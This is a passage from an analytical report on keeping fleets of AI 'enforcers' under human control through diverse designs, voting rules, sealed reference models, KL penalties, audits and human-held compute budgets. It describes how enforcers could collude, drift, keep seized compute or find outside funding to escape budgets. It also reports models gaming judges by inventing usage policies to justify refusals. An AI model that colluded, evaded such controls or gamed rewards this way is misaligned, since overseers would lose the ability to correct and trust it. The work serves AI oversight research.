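Similar models are also poor checks on each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and the judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model as right only 67% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that judges also underrated models better than themselves, since a judge that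 has the wrong answer will mark the right one as a mistake. An old enforcer reviewing a better new one could therefore report the new one's improvements as faults.

### Mistakes, values and collusion

All of this evidence concerns mistakes, but an owner also hopes that diverse enforcers will not drift in the same direction or cooperate against people. Two enforcers with correlated values might agree about which programs are clearly rogue and both be too willing to shut down doubtful ones. A test of accuracy on clear cases would not detect this.

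There is a little indirect evidence that models from different developers have different values. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested how 60 language models behaved when a user pushed back against their advice. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave way in both conversations about dropping out of education, and seven of them gave way in no others. Some mannerisms also varied by developer. This suggests that models from one company can share dispositions that other companies' models lack, but giving way to a determined user is very different from exceeding a mandate.

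The experiments on subliminal learning support diversity more directly, because hidden traits usually passed only between models that shared a base. An enforcer built on a different base model should therefore be less likely to pick up another enforcer's drift from its records. Using different base models would not stop enforcers from drifting in the same direction for the same reason. If three companies all choose enforcers by the number of systems they shut down, all three products may become harsher without any trait passing between them.

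Enforcers can collude even if they make different mistakes and have different values. Competing companies can fix prices even though each would like to ruin the other, and two enforcers of very different design could agree to overlook each other's unauthorised copies. Similarity might make such agreements easier. Goel and colleagues suggest that it could help AI agents scheme together, but they did not test this. No experiment has yet shown whether diverse enforcers would collude less than identical ones.

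An owner could test an enforcer for collusion by sending it a forged offer from another enforcer, such as a promise to ignore its mistakes if it does the same, and checking whether it reports the offer. Limiting communication between enforcers would also help prevent collusion, but it would slow warnings about real rogue AIs.

A single attack can also defeat all the enforcers, even if their mistakes, values and loyalties are different. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system designed with two spares. Three enforcers that receive updates from the same server, or run on the same make of chip, share this kind of weakness.

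### Competition between designs

When a fleet contains several designs, selection can favor one of them until few copies of the others remain. Suppose a fleet starts with equal numbers of three designs, whose copies each make 100, 110 and 120 shutdowns a round respectively, and after every round the owner allots copies in proportion to each design's total shutdowns. The design with the most shutdowns will make up 63% of the fleet after ten rounds and 93% after 30. The extra shutdowns that gave it the lead may all have been wrong, and the owner will have lost most of the copies of other designs that could have objected to them.

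The simplest remedy is to fix each design's share, for example at a third, regardless of its score. Selection could then act only among enforcers of the same design. But if the owner used the same score for all three designs, they might still grow alike, as the Core War programs did in performance, though not in code. Fixed shares also keep a weak design in service, and Chen's results suggest that weak voters can make a majority vote worse than the best voter alone. If the owner corrected this by training the weak design on the strong one's answers, the two would become more similar. It would be safer to require every design to pass the same minimum test and let its developers decide how to meet it.

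A company whose enforcer competes with one of a different design for compute and contracts has good reason to expose its rival's wrong shutdowns, which the rival might prefer to hide. But competition also rewards haste if the credit for a capture goes to whichever enforcer acts first, because one that checks a suspect for a minute will beat one that checks for ten. Giving equal credit to every enforcer that reached the right verdict, whether or not it acted, would remove the advantage of acting first.

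Enforcers of different designs might also attack each other by mistake. An enforcer that scans unfamiliar machines and reads other programs' memory looks much like a rogue AI, especially to an enforcer that has never encountered its design. A register of authorised enforcers would prevent some of these mistakes. To keep registration from protecting a corrupt enforcer, the owner could let one enforcer pause another briefly but require a person to approve anything more.

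### How many enforcers should have to agree

Some older systems were designed to stop when their programs disagreed. According to Knight and Leveson, two separate programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed by too much for too long, because the crew could land without it. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and any difference between them turned the lights red.

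Both systems had a safe state to fall back on. An enforcer often has none, since leaving a rogue AI running can be dangerous and so can shutting down a hospital's software. The choice of voting rule therefore trades one kind of error against the other. Suppose that each of three enforcers misses 5% of rogue AIs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless systems. The table compares separate errors with a case where half of each enforcer's errors are ones that all three make together:

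| Votes needed for a shutdown | Rogue AIs missed, separate errors | Harmless systems hit, separate errors | Rogue AIs missed, half shared | Harmless systems hit, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single enforcer | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% | 2.7% | 0.51% |
| All three | 14.3% | 0.0001% | 9.8% | 0.50% |

With separate errors, requiring all three enforcers to agree almost eliminates wrongful shutdowns but nearly triples the misses. With shared errors, requiring unanimity wrongly shuts down almost as many harmless systems as a two-out-of-three vote does, and misses more than three times as many rogue AIs. Whether errors are separate or shared, a two-out-of-three vote causes fewer wrongful shutdowns and misses fewer rogue AIs than a single enforcer. But shared errors make its wrongful shutdowns about 17 times as common,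 raising them from about 3,000 to 51,000 among 10 million harmless systems.

A strict rule can also make a fleet look better than it is. One of Knight and Leveson's critics argued that a voting system fails only if it gives a wrong answer, not if it gives none. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard any program would become perfectly reliable if it always stopped without answering. Similarly, a fleet that almost never reached agreement would make very few wrongful shutdowns while rogue AIs spread, so its owner would also have to count the rogue AIs it failed to stop.

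The rule also determines what a rogue AI gains by taking over one enforcer. If any one enforcer can order a shutdown, the captured one can shut down any AI. If all three must agree, the captured one can protect any rogue AI by withholding its vote. Overloading an enforcer would have the same effect if the owner counted silence as a vote against shutdown. Under a two-out-of-three rule, a captured enforcer can do neither alone, but the other two must both vote to shut down any rogue AI it protects. If their errors are independent, they would miss about 10% of rogue AIs.

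An owner could require more votes for more severe actions. One vote could be enough to pause a suspect for an hour, two could disconnect it, and deleting it could require all three votes and a person's approval. Requiring only one vote for a pause would catch most rogue AIs early, and the strictest rule would apply only where a mistake was permanent. A captured enforcer could still cause damage by pausing thousands of harmless systems at once, so each enforcer would need a limit on how many pauses it could order before someone investigated.

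## Comparing enforcers with a sealed reference model

Enforcers with different designs can still drift in the same direction, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it. People might detect this drift by testing and approving one model, storing it unchanged as the reference model, and comparing every later enforcer with it.

The keepers of the stored file would compute a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file, to show that nobody has altered it. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. The keepers can publish it without releasing the model. But a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the software that runs it, so they would have to seal those too.

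An owner could use the reference in three ways:

| Use | What the owner does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in training | Penalises a new model for departing from the reference | Common for ordinary models, though some developers have dropped it |
| Yardstick in audits | Gives both models the same cases and compares their answers or internal activity | Developers compare the answers of successive versions, while internal comparison is mostly research |
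| Backup | Puts the reference back to work if a later model fails | Companies restore earlier versions, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users |

In all of these, the reference is usually a recent model. Keeping one approved model for years as the standard for a whole lineage of enforcers is only a proposal.

### The penalty on divergence

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards some of a model's responses more than others. With a reference model, the training tries to maximise:

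reward − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The "policy" π is the new model's probability of giving each possible response, and π_ref is the reference's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the reference's. To calculate it, the developer takes responses from the new model, divides each one's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. The number β sets how heavily divergence counts against reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, a model may exploit errors in the reward.

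Suppose the reference shuts down 10% of doubtful targets, and a bad score gives one point for each shutdown and none for restraint. Without a penalty, training would push the new enforcer towards shutting down all of them. With a penalty of weight β, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of a shutdown by e^(1/β). The enforcer then shuts down 23% of doubtful targets if β is 1, 45% if β is 0.5 and 99.96% if β is 0.1. The penalty limits how much the bad score changes the enforcer's behaviour, but the change is still for the worse. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and recommends improving the reward itself.

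It also matters which model serves as the reference. The next table keeps β at 1 and assumes that training reaches the best trade-off every time:

| Version | Shutdowns with a sealed reference | Shutdowns if each version's reference is its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 23% | 45% |
| 3 | 23% | 69% |
| 5 | 23% | 94% |
| 10 | 23% | 99.96% |

Updating the reference ten times has the same effect as making the penalty ten times weaker, even though each version stays close to the one before it.

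Developers still have a good reason to update the reference model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training with a fixed reference can stall. In their example, the starting model would find the best response within about six attempts on average. Training then made that response extremely rare, even as the average reward rose, because other fairly good responses crowded it out. Recovery took exponentially many steps, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent this. Repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest model reduced the problem. The proofs concern simplified models, but they suggest that an owner might want two references, one updated during training and a sealed one to measure how far the first has moved.

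### Rare situations

The divergence is an average over cases, so a large change in a rare situation barely affects it. Suppose one case in 10,000 involves a hospital's software during an emergency. The reference would shut the software down once in 1,000 such cases, and the new enforcer always would. This adds ln(1,000)/10,000, or about 0.0007, to the divergence. Now suppose instead that every case is an ordinary doubtful one, and that the enforcer shuts down 12% of targets while the reference shuts down 10%. The divergence would be about 0.0021, so the penalty for this minor change would be three times the penalty for the disastrous one.

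In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) estimate that if the new model gives some response a small fraction α of the time, and the reference gives it a much smaller fraction q, the divergence is about α·ln(α/q). They prove that if errors in the reward are "heavy-tailed", meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, a model can get an unlimited reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the reference. If the errors have light tails and are unrelated to real quality, the divergence penalty can work well. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. An enforcement score with a huge bonus for certain rare captures might have heavy tails, so an owner should cap the reward for any single case.

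The comparison is also less reliable in new situations. A reference trained to imitate trusted people has no examples of what they would do in circumstances missing from its training data, so it gives some probability even to actions they would never take. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that, under an idealised form of imitation, a model can exploit this. It can behave acceptably until something simple but unprecedented happens, then switch to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward, with little added divergence from the reference. Training the reference on more data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. Enforcers would meet such events whenever rogue AIs invented a new disguise.

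Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They capped the teacher's total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 units per conversation. Under the higher cap, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and silence counted as neutral instead of negative. Most of the divergence came at the start, since the original model also predicts more silence once a conversation has gone silent. An AI judge preferred the original model's conversations 89% of the time. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the cap, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per word was lower. They therefore advise developers to watch total divergence. For an enforcer, that means adding it up over a whole operation.

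The penalty also works mainly in one direction. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that it discourages responses the reference would rarely give, but does not directly discourage a model from dropping responses the reference often gives. Suppose that in doubtful cases the reference asks a person half the time and pauses the target the other half. A new enforcer that always pauses the target in these cases has a divergence from the reference of only ln 2, or about 0.69. Measured the other way, from the reference to the new enforcer, the divergence would be infinite.

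*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures it the other way round, and only on a chosen set of safety cases. An owner could do the same with cases about the enforcer's mandate, so that thousands of routine decisions would not dilute them. This would protect only the situations someone thought to include.

### What the penalty prevents in practice

In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues demonstrated the problem the penalty is meant to limit. As training moved a model further from its starting point, its score from an imperfect judge kept rising, but its score from a better judge rose and then fell.

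More recent work gives mixed results. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested the penalty against emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training that Betley and colleagues found. They trained a small Qwen model on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. The penalty reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions by more than 90% in every area, from between 4% and 26% to between 0.4% and 2.2%.

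The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, it answered correctly 30% to 38% of the time after ordinary training, but never more than 1% of the time with the penalty. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, so the problem may be limited to tasks that contradict what the reference model has learned. An enforcer might face such a task if rogue AIs began to imitate programs that the reference model classified as safe. Kaczér and colleagues also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread.

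Other developers have stopped using the penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out. Liu, Yu and colleagues also left it out in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), after finding that it did not improve performance. Some of their models learned to fool the AI judges by refusing a request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it and then praising the refusal. An enforcer with a similar habit could invent a rule to justify each shutdown. Because some developers omit the penalty, an owner would need to ask whether a supplier's enforcer was trained with it.

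### How many cases an audit needs

In an audit, the later enforcer and the reference model receive the same cases, and people count each one's improper actions, such as shutdowns outside the mandate. Storing the model itself is better than storing only its answers, because auditors can then give it new cases that no later enforcer could have seen in training.

The number of cases depends on the size of the change. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' rates of improper action, each model needs about:

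n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. The audit has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when the rate has not changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂.

| Reference's rate | Later enforcer's rate | Cases per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
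| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

A sealed reference is worth keeping because it makes gradual drift much easier to detect. If the rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each version, it goes from 1% to 2% over ten versions. An owner who compares each version only with the one before it needs 163,000 cases per model to detect the first step and about 300,000 to detect the last. Comparing the tenth version with the original takes 2,300 cases per model.

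The formula treats the two models' results as independent. If the later enforcer repeated all of the reference's improper actions and added some of its own, an audit that compared the results case by case would need only about 780 cases to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. If nothing changed over 50 versions, testing each one at 5% significance would still produce two or three false alarms on average, so an owner should repeat a failed audit with new cases before acting on it.

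Counting disastrous actions in tests is a poor way to estimate how often they will happen. If an enforcer handles 300,000 cases without one, the owner can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 100,000 (three divided by the number of cases). As in the earlier example, a large fleet failing at that rate would still cause about ten disasters a day. The limit also holds only if the test cases resemble real ones and the enforcer does not behave better when it recognises a test.

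Auditors also have to know what to count. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) note in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard tests measure only what their designers had in mind and so miss unexpected changes between versions. They compared automatic methods for finding such changes and found that having a language model describe how two models' answers differed worked about as well as a more complicated method based on the models' internal features. Auditors could use the simpler method to decide what to count, then measure the change on fresh cases.

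### Comparing what happens inside the models

Two enforcers can give the same answer for different reasons, so auditors might also compare their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, in research published by Anthropic, introduced persona vectors for this purpose. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe how to make one:

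1. Instruct a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and collect its responses to a set of questions.
2. Instruct it not to show the trait, and collect its responses again.
3. Average the activations in each group and subtract the second average from the first.

The result is a vector, v, that represents a direction in the model's internal space. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures how far a new response's activations point in that direction with the formula ⟨a, v⟩, where a is the response's average activation. Adding v to the activations while the model is writing strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

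*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the 2025 research found the vectors could predict and control personality changes caused by narrow training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists monitoring among the vectors' uses. An owner could make a vector for exceeding the mandate and run the reference model and the later enforcer on the same cases. If the later enforcer scored higher on that vector on average, that would be a warning, even if its answers had not yet changed.

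Nobody has shown that this method works for enforcers, and Zeng and colleagues found limits when they tested vectors for 53 traits in two open models. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce examples of "evil" behaviour, so they could not make that vector in the usual way and had to take it from a version of the model with further training. An owner might have the same trouble with the traits that matter most. Autonomy, opportunism and seven other traits of AI agents were already so strong in both models that adding the vectors changed them little, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a vector could register a further increase.

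A vector may stay useful for some time within a lineage. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from an OLMo model early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. An enforcer built on a different base would need another method, because the same direction may mean something different there. One candidate is a crosscoder, which learns features shared by two models and features that only one of them has. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several crosscoder versions on ten models that researchers had deliberately altered by narrow training. The new version found the change in all ten, including one altered through subliminal learning, while older versions found it in four to six. However, each test model had one planted change, which is probably easier to find than many small ones spread over fifty model versions.

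### The kilogram in the vault

From 1889 to 2019, measurement scientists relied on a sealed standard for mass. The kilogram was by definition the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype Kilogram, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept in a vault near Paris. Opening the vault took three keys, held by three different authorities.

The BIPM compared the prototype kilogram with its official copies only a few times. Davis (2003) reports in *The SI unit of mass* that most of these copies had gained about 50 micrograms relative to the prototype in a century. Nobody could tell whether the copies had become heavier or the prototype lighter, and comparing them could not rule out that they had all drifted together. Because the prototype defined the kilogram, any change in its mass would have appeared as an error in the mass of everything else.

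Another drift went unnoticed because the prototype was locked away. After 1992 the BIPM used a set of working standards for routine measurements and checked them against each other. These checks could show that one standard had changed relative to the rest, but not that all of them were losing mass. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reports that when the BIPM took out the prototype again in 2014, it found that the mass unit it had been supplying was off by 35 micrograms. The working standards had lost between 18 and 88 micrograms each, and the most used had lost the most, perhaps through wear. The prototype's official copies, which had also been in storage, had changed relative to it by an average of only 1 microgram.

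A digital reference avoids part of this problem. Its file does not wear out, and its fingerprint shows whether the file has changed. If the file is unchanged and a later enforcer behaves differently from it under the same conditions, the enforcer has changed. The fingerprint cannot show which of the two behaves better. Other parts of the audit can also drift. If human judges gradually become more tolerant of harsh shutdowns, they may mark the reference's caution as a fault. An owner could detect this by mixing old cases, with the original verdicts hidden, into each new audit.

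The working standards show the risk of a fleet in which enforcers check only each other. A fixed standard also helps only if people check against it. The BIPM later divided its working standards into some for current use and others for limited use, which let it estimate the wear on those used more often. An owner could similarly audit every version with one set of cases and reserve a second set for a yearly check, so that developers could not gradually fit their enforcers to the second set.

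### Flaws, age and frozen values

The people who approve a reference may miss a flaw in it. If the reference and all its descendants would attack the same harmless hospital program, comparing them will show no difference, and restoring the reference will not fix the flaw. The audit therefore also needs test cases whose right answers people have established independently of the model. Metrologists eventually replaced the prototype kilogram with a definition based on the Planck constant. Enforcement has no such constant, but a written mandate and a court's verdict on a past shutdown are at least independent of the model.

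A reference model also goes out of date, and a good enforcer should behave differently from it when facing a new kind of rogue AI. Auditors could reduce this problem by comparing conduct instead of skill. They could give both models a file explaining the new threat, then check whether each stays within its mandate, reports doubts honestly and obeys an order to stop. An old reference used as a backup enforcer would be safer if it could only pause targets until people had trained a replacement.

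The reference may become too weak to judge its successors. A much more capable enforcer might rely on evidence the reference cannot follow, and Kim and colleagues found that AI judges tend to underrate models better than themselves. The reference can still supply a baseline while people, with other tools, decide which answer is right. An owner could also approve a series of stronger references, each helping to check the next. This would bring back the problem of the moving reference unless people also compared each one with the original on cases simple enough for both. There may be no good comparison for decisions that only the newest enforcer can understand, which is a reason not to give it authority over them.

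The last objection is that a sealed model would freeze the values of whoever approved it. Some evidence suggests that models reflect the outlook of the places that produce them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found internal features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two Chinese models, and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. An enforcer's reference model might similarly treat privacy software as suspicious because its approvers did, and later enforcers that were more tolerant would then fail their audits.

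People could deal with this by amending the reference through a slow procedure of their own, as they did with the kilogram. In 2013 an advisory committee set conditions for replacing the prototype, including close agreement between at least three independent experiments that used more than one method. The change took effect six years later, with the new definition chosen to keep the kilogram the same size. A new reference for enforcers could require months of public testing, then approval from each of several bodies, including representatives of the people whose systems the enforcers can shut down. Enforcers could supply evidence of faults in the old reference but would not vote on its replacement or help train it.

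A slow amendment procedure would leave known faults in place, so the owner would need a public list of exceptions that auditors could apply in the meantime, each with an expiry date. Amendments can also add up, as small changes between versions do. The keepers should therefore store every earlier reference and, at each amendment, publish how the new one differs from both the first and the previous one. If the enforcers' values had changed a great deal after twenty amendments, people could see whether they had intended so large a change.

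## Human control of the enforcers' computing budget

A sealed reference model can reveal that enforcers have changed, but people can take power away from them only by controlling the resources they run on. Under a human-held budget, enforcers would receive compute, money and access for a fixed period, such as three months, and all three would lapse unless a body of people voted to renew them. The enforcers could not keep anything they seized. Nobody is known to run a fleet of AI enforcers this way, so the evidence comes from legislatures, police forces, armies and one formal model of AI populations.

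### The power of the purse

Legislatures have long used money to restrain governments that command armies. *The Federalist 58* (1788), usually attributed to James Madison, argues that the House of Representatives can always defend itself because it alone can propose the taxes that government needs, and can refuse them. It calls this power over the purse the "most compleat and effectual weapon" that the people's representatives could have, and cites the British House of Commons, which had used it to reduce the powers of the other branches of government. The American constitution also forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so Congress can shrink the army by declining to renew its funding.

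Madison considers the objection that the House might give way first, because refusing money also hurts the House. He replies that the few people in high and lasting office will yield because they have the most to lose from a breakdown of government. With AI enforcers, the people refusing the money could have more to lose. An enforcer may not care whether its servers shut down, while the people it protects would be exposed within minutes. Those people can threaten to cut its computing budget only if they could tolerate losing its protection.

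The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that a legislature may know what a service is worth to it but not what the service costs. The agency knows both and is often the only supplier, so it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Niskanen assumed that agency heads want the largest budget they can get.

Suppose that enforcement using Q thousand chips is worth 100Q − Q² million dollars a year to the public and costs 60Q million. The public gains most from 20,000 chips, which are worth $1.6 billion and cost $1.2 billion. An agency could instead ask for 40,000 chips and insist that nothing smaller would work. These would be worth $2.4 billion and cost the same amount, so the legislature would have no reason to refuse, but the public would gain nothing. Niskanen's standard result is that the agency ends up at twice the best size.

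Critics replied that legislatures can audit agencies, hide how much they are willing to pay and buy from rivals. Niskanen later put more weight on agencies' wish for money they can spend freely than on the size of their budgets. The owner of AI enforcers can easily measure how much compute they used, but not how much they needed. Their supplier can argue after a quiet month that the budget worked, and after a bad month that it was too small. The owner could test these claims by giving the enforcers in some parts of the network 20% less compute for three months and comparing how many planted rogue AIs they caught in each part.

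### Police who keep what they seize

A budget restrains an agency only if the agency cannot fund itself. American police can partly fund themselves through civil forfeiture, in which the government takes property it suspects of a link to crime without having to convict the owner. In many states the police keep some or all of the proceeds. *Policing for Profit* (2026), by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against the practice, counts almost $300 million in state forfeitures in 2023, from 45 states, and $4.5 billion in federal ones.

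Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski (2017), in *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives*, studied a federal law of 1984 that let local police receive up to 80% of the proceeds (90% in the first years) if they seized property jointly with federal agents or passed it to them afterwards. Some states had already let police keep everything, so the law changed little there. In others the police had kept nothing. Kantor and colleagues compared the two kinds of state before and after 1984, using crime reports from 591 counties and arrests by 187 police agencies:

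| Outcome | Change where police gained most | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Drug arrests | Up about 37% | Clear only from 1988 |
| Arrests for violent and property crime | No clear change | |
| Traffic deaths | Up 18% to 23% | Suggests fewer traffic patrols, but only indirectly |
| Reported crime | Down 17% | Down 10% when larger counties count for more, and fading in the 1990s |

The fall in crime is the best argument for letting enforcers keep what they seize. Most of the fall was in burglary and theft, where the prospect of losing the proceeds might deter people. But the 1984 law also changed sentencing and bail, which may have affected the two kinds of state differently. Kantor and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if counties were separate cases, although the forfeiture rules varied only by state. This can make results look more certain than they are.

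New Mexico later did the reverse when it abolished civil forfeiture in 2015 and, according to the Institute for Justice's *New Mexico Ended Civil Forfeiture* (2024), sent all remaining forfeiture proceeds to the state's general fund. *Does Civil Forfeiture Fight Crime?* (McDonald, Weeks and Carpenter, 2024) used nine years of monthly data and found that crime there did not worsen relative to comparison states. The evidence comes from one state and the same campaigning institute, but it does not suggest that police need forfeiture money to do their job.

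There is broader evidence for the shift in what police do. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004) found that when a state's law let police keep ten percentage points more of what they seized, they seized about 19 cents more per resident, against an average of $1.14. The increase was about 28 cents where county governments did little to claw the money back. In states that let police keep more, a larger share of drug arrests were for possession rather than sale. Baicker and Jacobson mention that police in New York once put roadblocks on the southbound lanes of a motorway, where they could find drug buyers carrying cash, rather than the northbound lanes, where they could find sellers carrying drugs.

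Many counties offset what their police seized through the federal programme by cutting their own police funding the next year, by roughly a dollar or more for each dollar seized. A legislature can therefore cancel much of the incentive to seize property by subtracting seizures from the next budget, as long as the seizures are smaller than the budget. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) reports that in 2003 the police of Refugio, a small town in Texas, had forfeitures worth more than three times their annual budget. One officer had found $2.8 million in cash at a highway stop. A court later sent the police chief to prison for spending the money recklessly.

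Makowsky and colleagues also found that, where the law made it easier for police to keep seized property, arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs and drunk driving rose when local governments ran deficits. Arrests of white people for the same offences did not show this pattern. One explanation they offer is that police avoid groups with the power to object. Owners of small sums have little reason to contest a forfeiture. The Institute for Justice puts the median cash forfeiture at $1,678 and the cost of contesting a simple case at $3,300.

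### Captured compute

An enforcer that could keep the chips it captured would have a reason to pursue a harmless program running on a thousand chips before a dangerous one running on a laptop. It might also let a rogue AI spread before capturing it. If the rogue AI held ten chips and doubled that number every week, waiting four weeks would let the enforcer capture 160. The enforcer would not need to plan any of this, because selection would favour whichever versions happened to bring in the most compute.

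Enforcers could also outgrow their budget, because they can use captured chips to capture more. Suppose an owner grants a fleet 1,000 chips and the fleet increases its holdings by 10% every month. After a year it would have about 3,100 chips, and if the owner then withdrew the entire grant, the fleet would keep more than two-thirds of its compute.

The rule against keeping seized machines must also apply to the enforcers' owner. A company that could sell captured chips would gain by breeding enforcers that captured many, even if the enforcers had a fixed computing budget. Seized machines should therefore go to a separate custodian, who returns them to their owners. Proceeds from selling unclaimed machines should go to public funds.

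Police have found ways around such rules. *Civil Asset Forfeiture Laws and Equitable Sharing Activity by the Police* examined nearly 600 local agencies between 2000 and 2012 and found that those under stricter or less generous state laws collected more through the federal programme. Kaste (2016) reported in *New Mexico Ended Civil Asset Forfeiture. Why Then Is It Still Happening?* that, a year after the state's reform, a family there could still lose its property without a conviction. Albuquerque kept seizing cars under a city ordinance until 2018. For the same reason, a ban on keeping captured compute would have to cover compute that an enforcer hands to a partner and gets back later.

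### Quotas, meters, licences and keys

The technical means of enforcing a budget differ a good deal in maturity:

| Mechanism | What it does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud quota | The provider refuses requests above an account's limit | In everyday use |
| Metering | The provider records how much each account uses | In everyday use for billing, but less developed for privately owned chips |
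| Expiring licence | Chips slow down or stop without a fresh licence | On sale in software; versions built into AI chips are designs and prototypes |
| Separate keyholders | A renewal needs signatures from several people | In use for other purposes, with no known use for an AI budget |

Cloud companies introduced quotas mainly to prevent accidental spending and manage capacity. A quota normally stays in force until someone changes it, so an owner who wanted it to expire would have to add a timer. Spending alerts are even weaker, because many only send a message by default.

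A licence to use a chip can expire without anyone acting. NVIDIA's software for dividing a chip among several virtual machines borrows a licence for a fixed time and reduces performance if it cannot renew it. In 2024 researchers at RAND and at the Center for a New American Security, two American think tanks, described licensing systems built into the chip itself. Each licence would name the chip and state how much work it may do, and the chip would check the licence's signature with a stored public key. A protected counter would run down as the chip worked, and at zero the chip would stop until it received a new licence.

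Most of this research concerns export controls, where the chip's owner may want to defeat the lock. An owner restraining its own enforcers would have an easier task, because it could buy lockable chips, guard the building and keep the enforcers away from the counter. Licensing only the enforcers' chips would also be much less intrusive than monitoring everyone's compute.

The enforcers' computing licences need human signatures. Suppose there are five keyholders, each of whom is unreachable 10% of the time and has a 5% chance of being pressured or tricked into signing an improper renewal. If any one signature is enough, an improper renewal has a 23% chance of going through. If all five must sign, a proper renewal fails 41% of the time. Requiring three of the five cuts the risk of an improper renewal to about 0.1% and the risk of blocking a proper one to about 0.9%, provided the keyholders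 fail independently, which they would not if they all worked for the same company. A very large body of voters might not be safer, since Madison warned that the more members an assembly has, the fewer people direct it.

### Ways around a budget

Madison's argument draws on the struggles between English kings and Parliament. The kings escaped Parliament's power of the purse for years at a time by finding other money. Charles I governed without Parliament from 1629 to 1640, partly by collecting "ship money", a levy for the navy that Parliament had not approved. In 1681 Charles II secured a secret subsidy from Louis XIV of France, dissolved Parliament and never called another.

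For an enforcer, the equivalent of ship money would be outside income, such as fees from customers who wanted extra protection. The equivalent of the French subsidy would be compute donated by a grateful company or by a government that wanted influence over the fleet. The enforcer could get both without breaking into anything, and its owner might welcome them. The budget would therefore have to count every resource, whoever supplied it. Auditors could also compare the fleet's work with its allowance. If its licensed chips can examine at most 10 million programs a day and it reports on 15 million, it is getting compute from another source.

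Dependence is the hardest escape from budget control to prevent, because people may come to need the enforcers so much that nobody dares to cut their computing budget. When Congress fails to fund the American government, the law still lets agencies continue work that protects life and property, so most federal police stay on duty. An owner could keep a cut possible by rehearsing it, for example by switching off a randomly chosen tenth of the fleet for a week every few months while people and simpler tools took over. If the owner cancelled these rehearsals as too dangerous, that would show that the owner could no longer use the budget to restrain the enforcers.

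### Whether dependence on humans keeps AI helpful

Human control of the computing budget makes enforcers depend on people, and Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might treat us kindly because they depend on us. Lo and Zhao test this idea in their model of humans and AI evolving together. Copies of one AI share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can affect them all, and they may then need people to restore them. An aligned copy uses a fraction c of its resources to help humans, while a self-directed copy uses all of its resources to replicate itself.

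In ordinary times the self-directed copies multiply faster. After a failure the aligned ones do better, if people prefer to restore them. Helping humans therefore works like insurance, and selection can favour a lineage in which a certain share of behaviour is aligned. If people give no help except after failures, that share is:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

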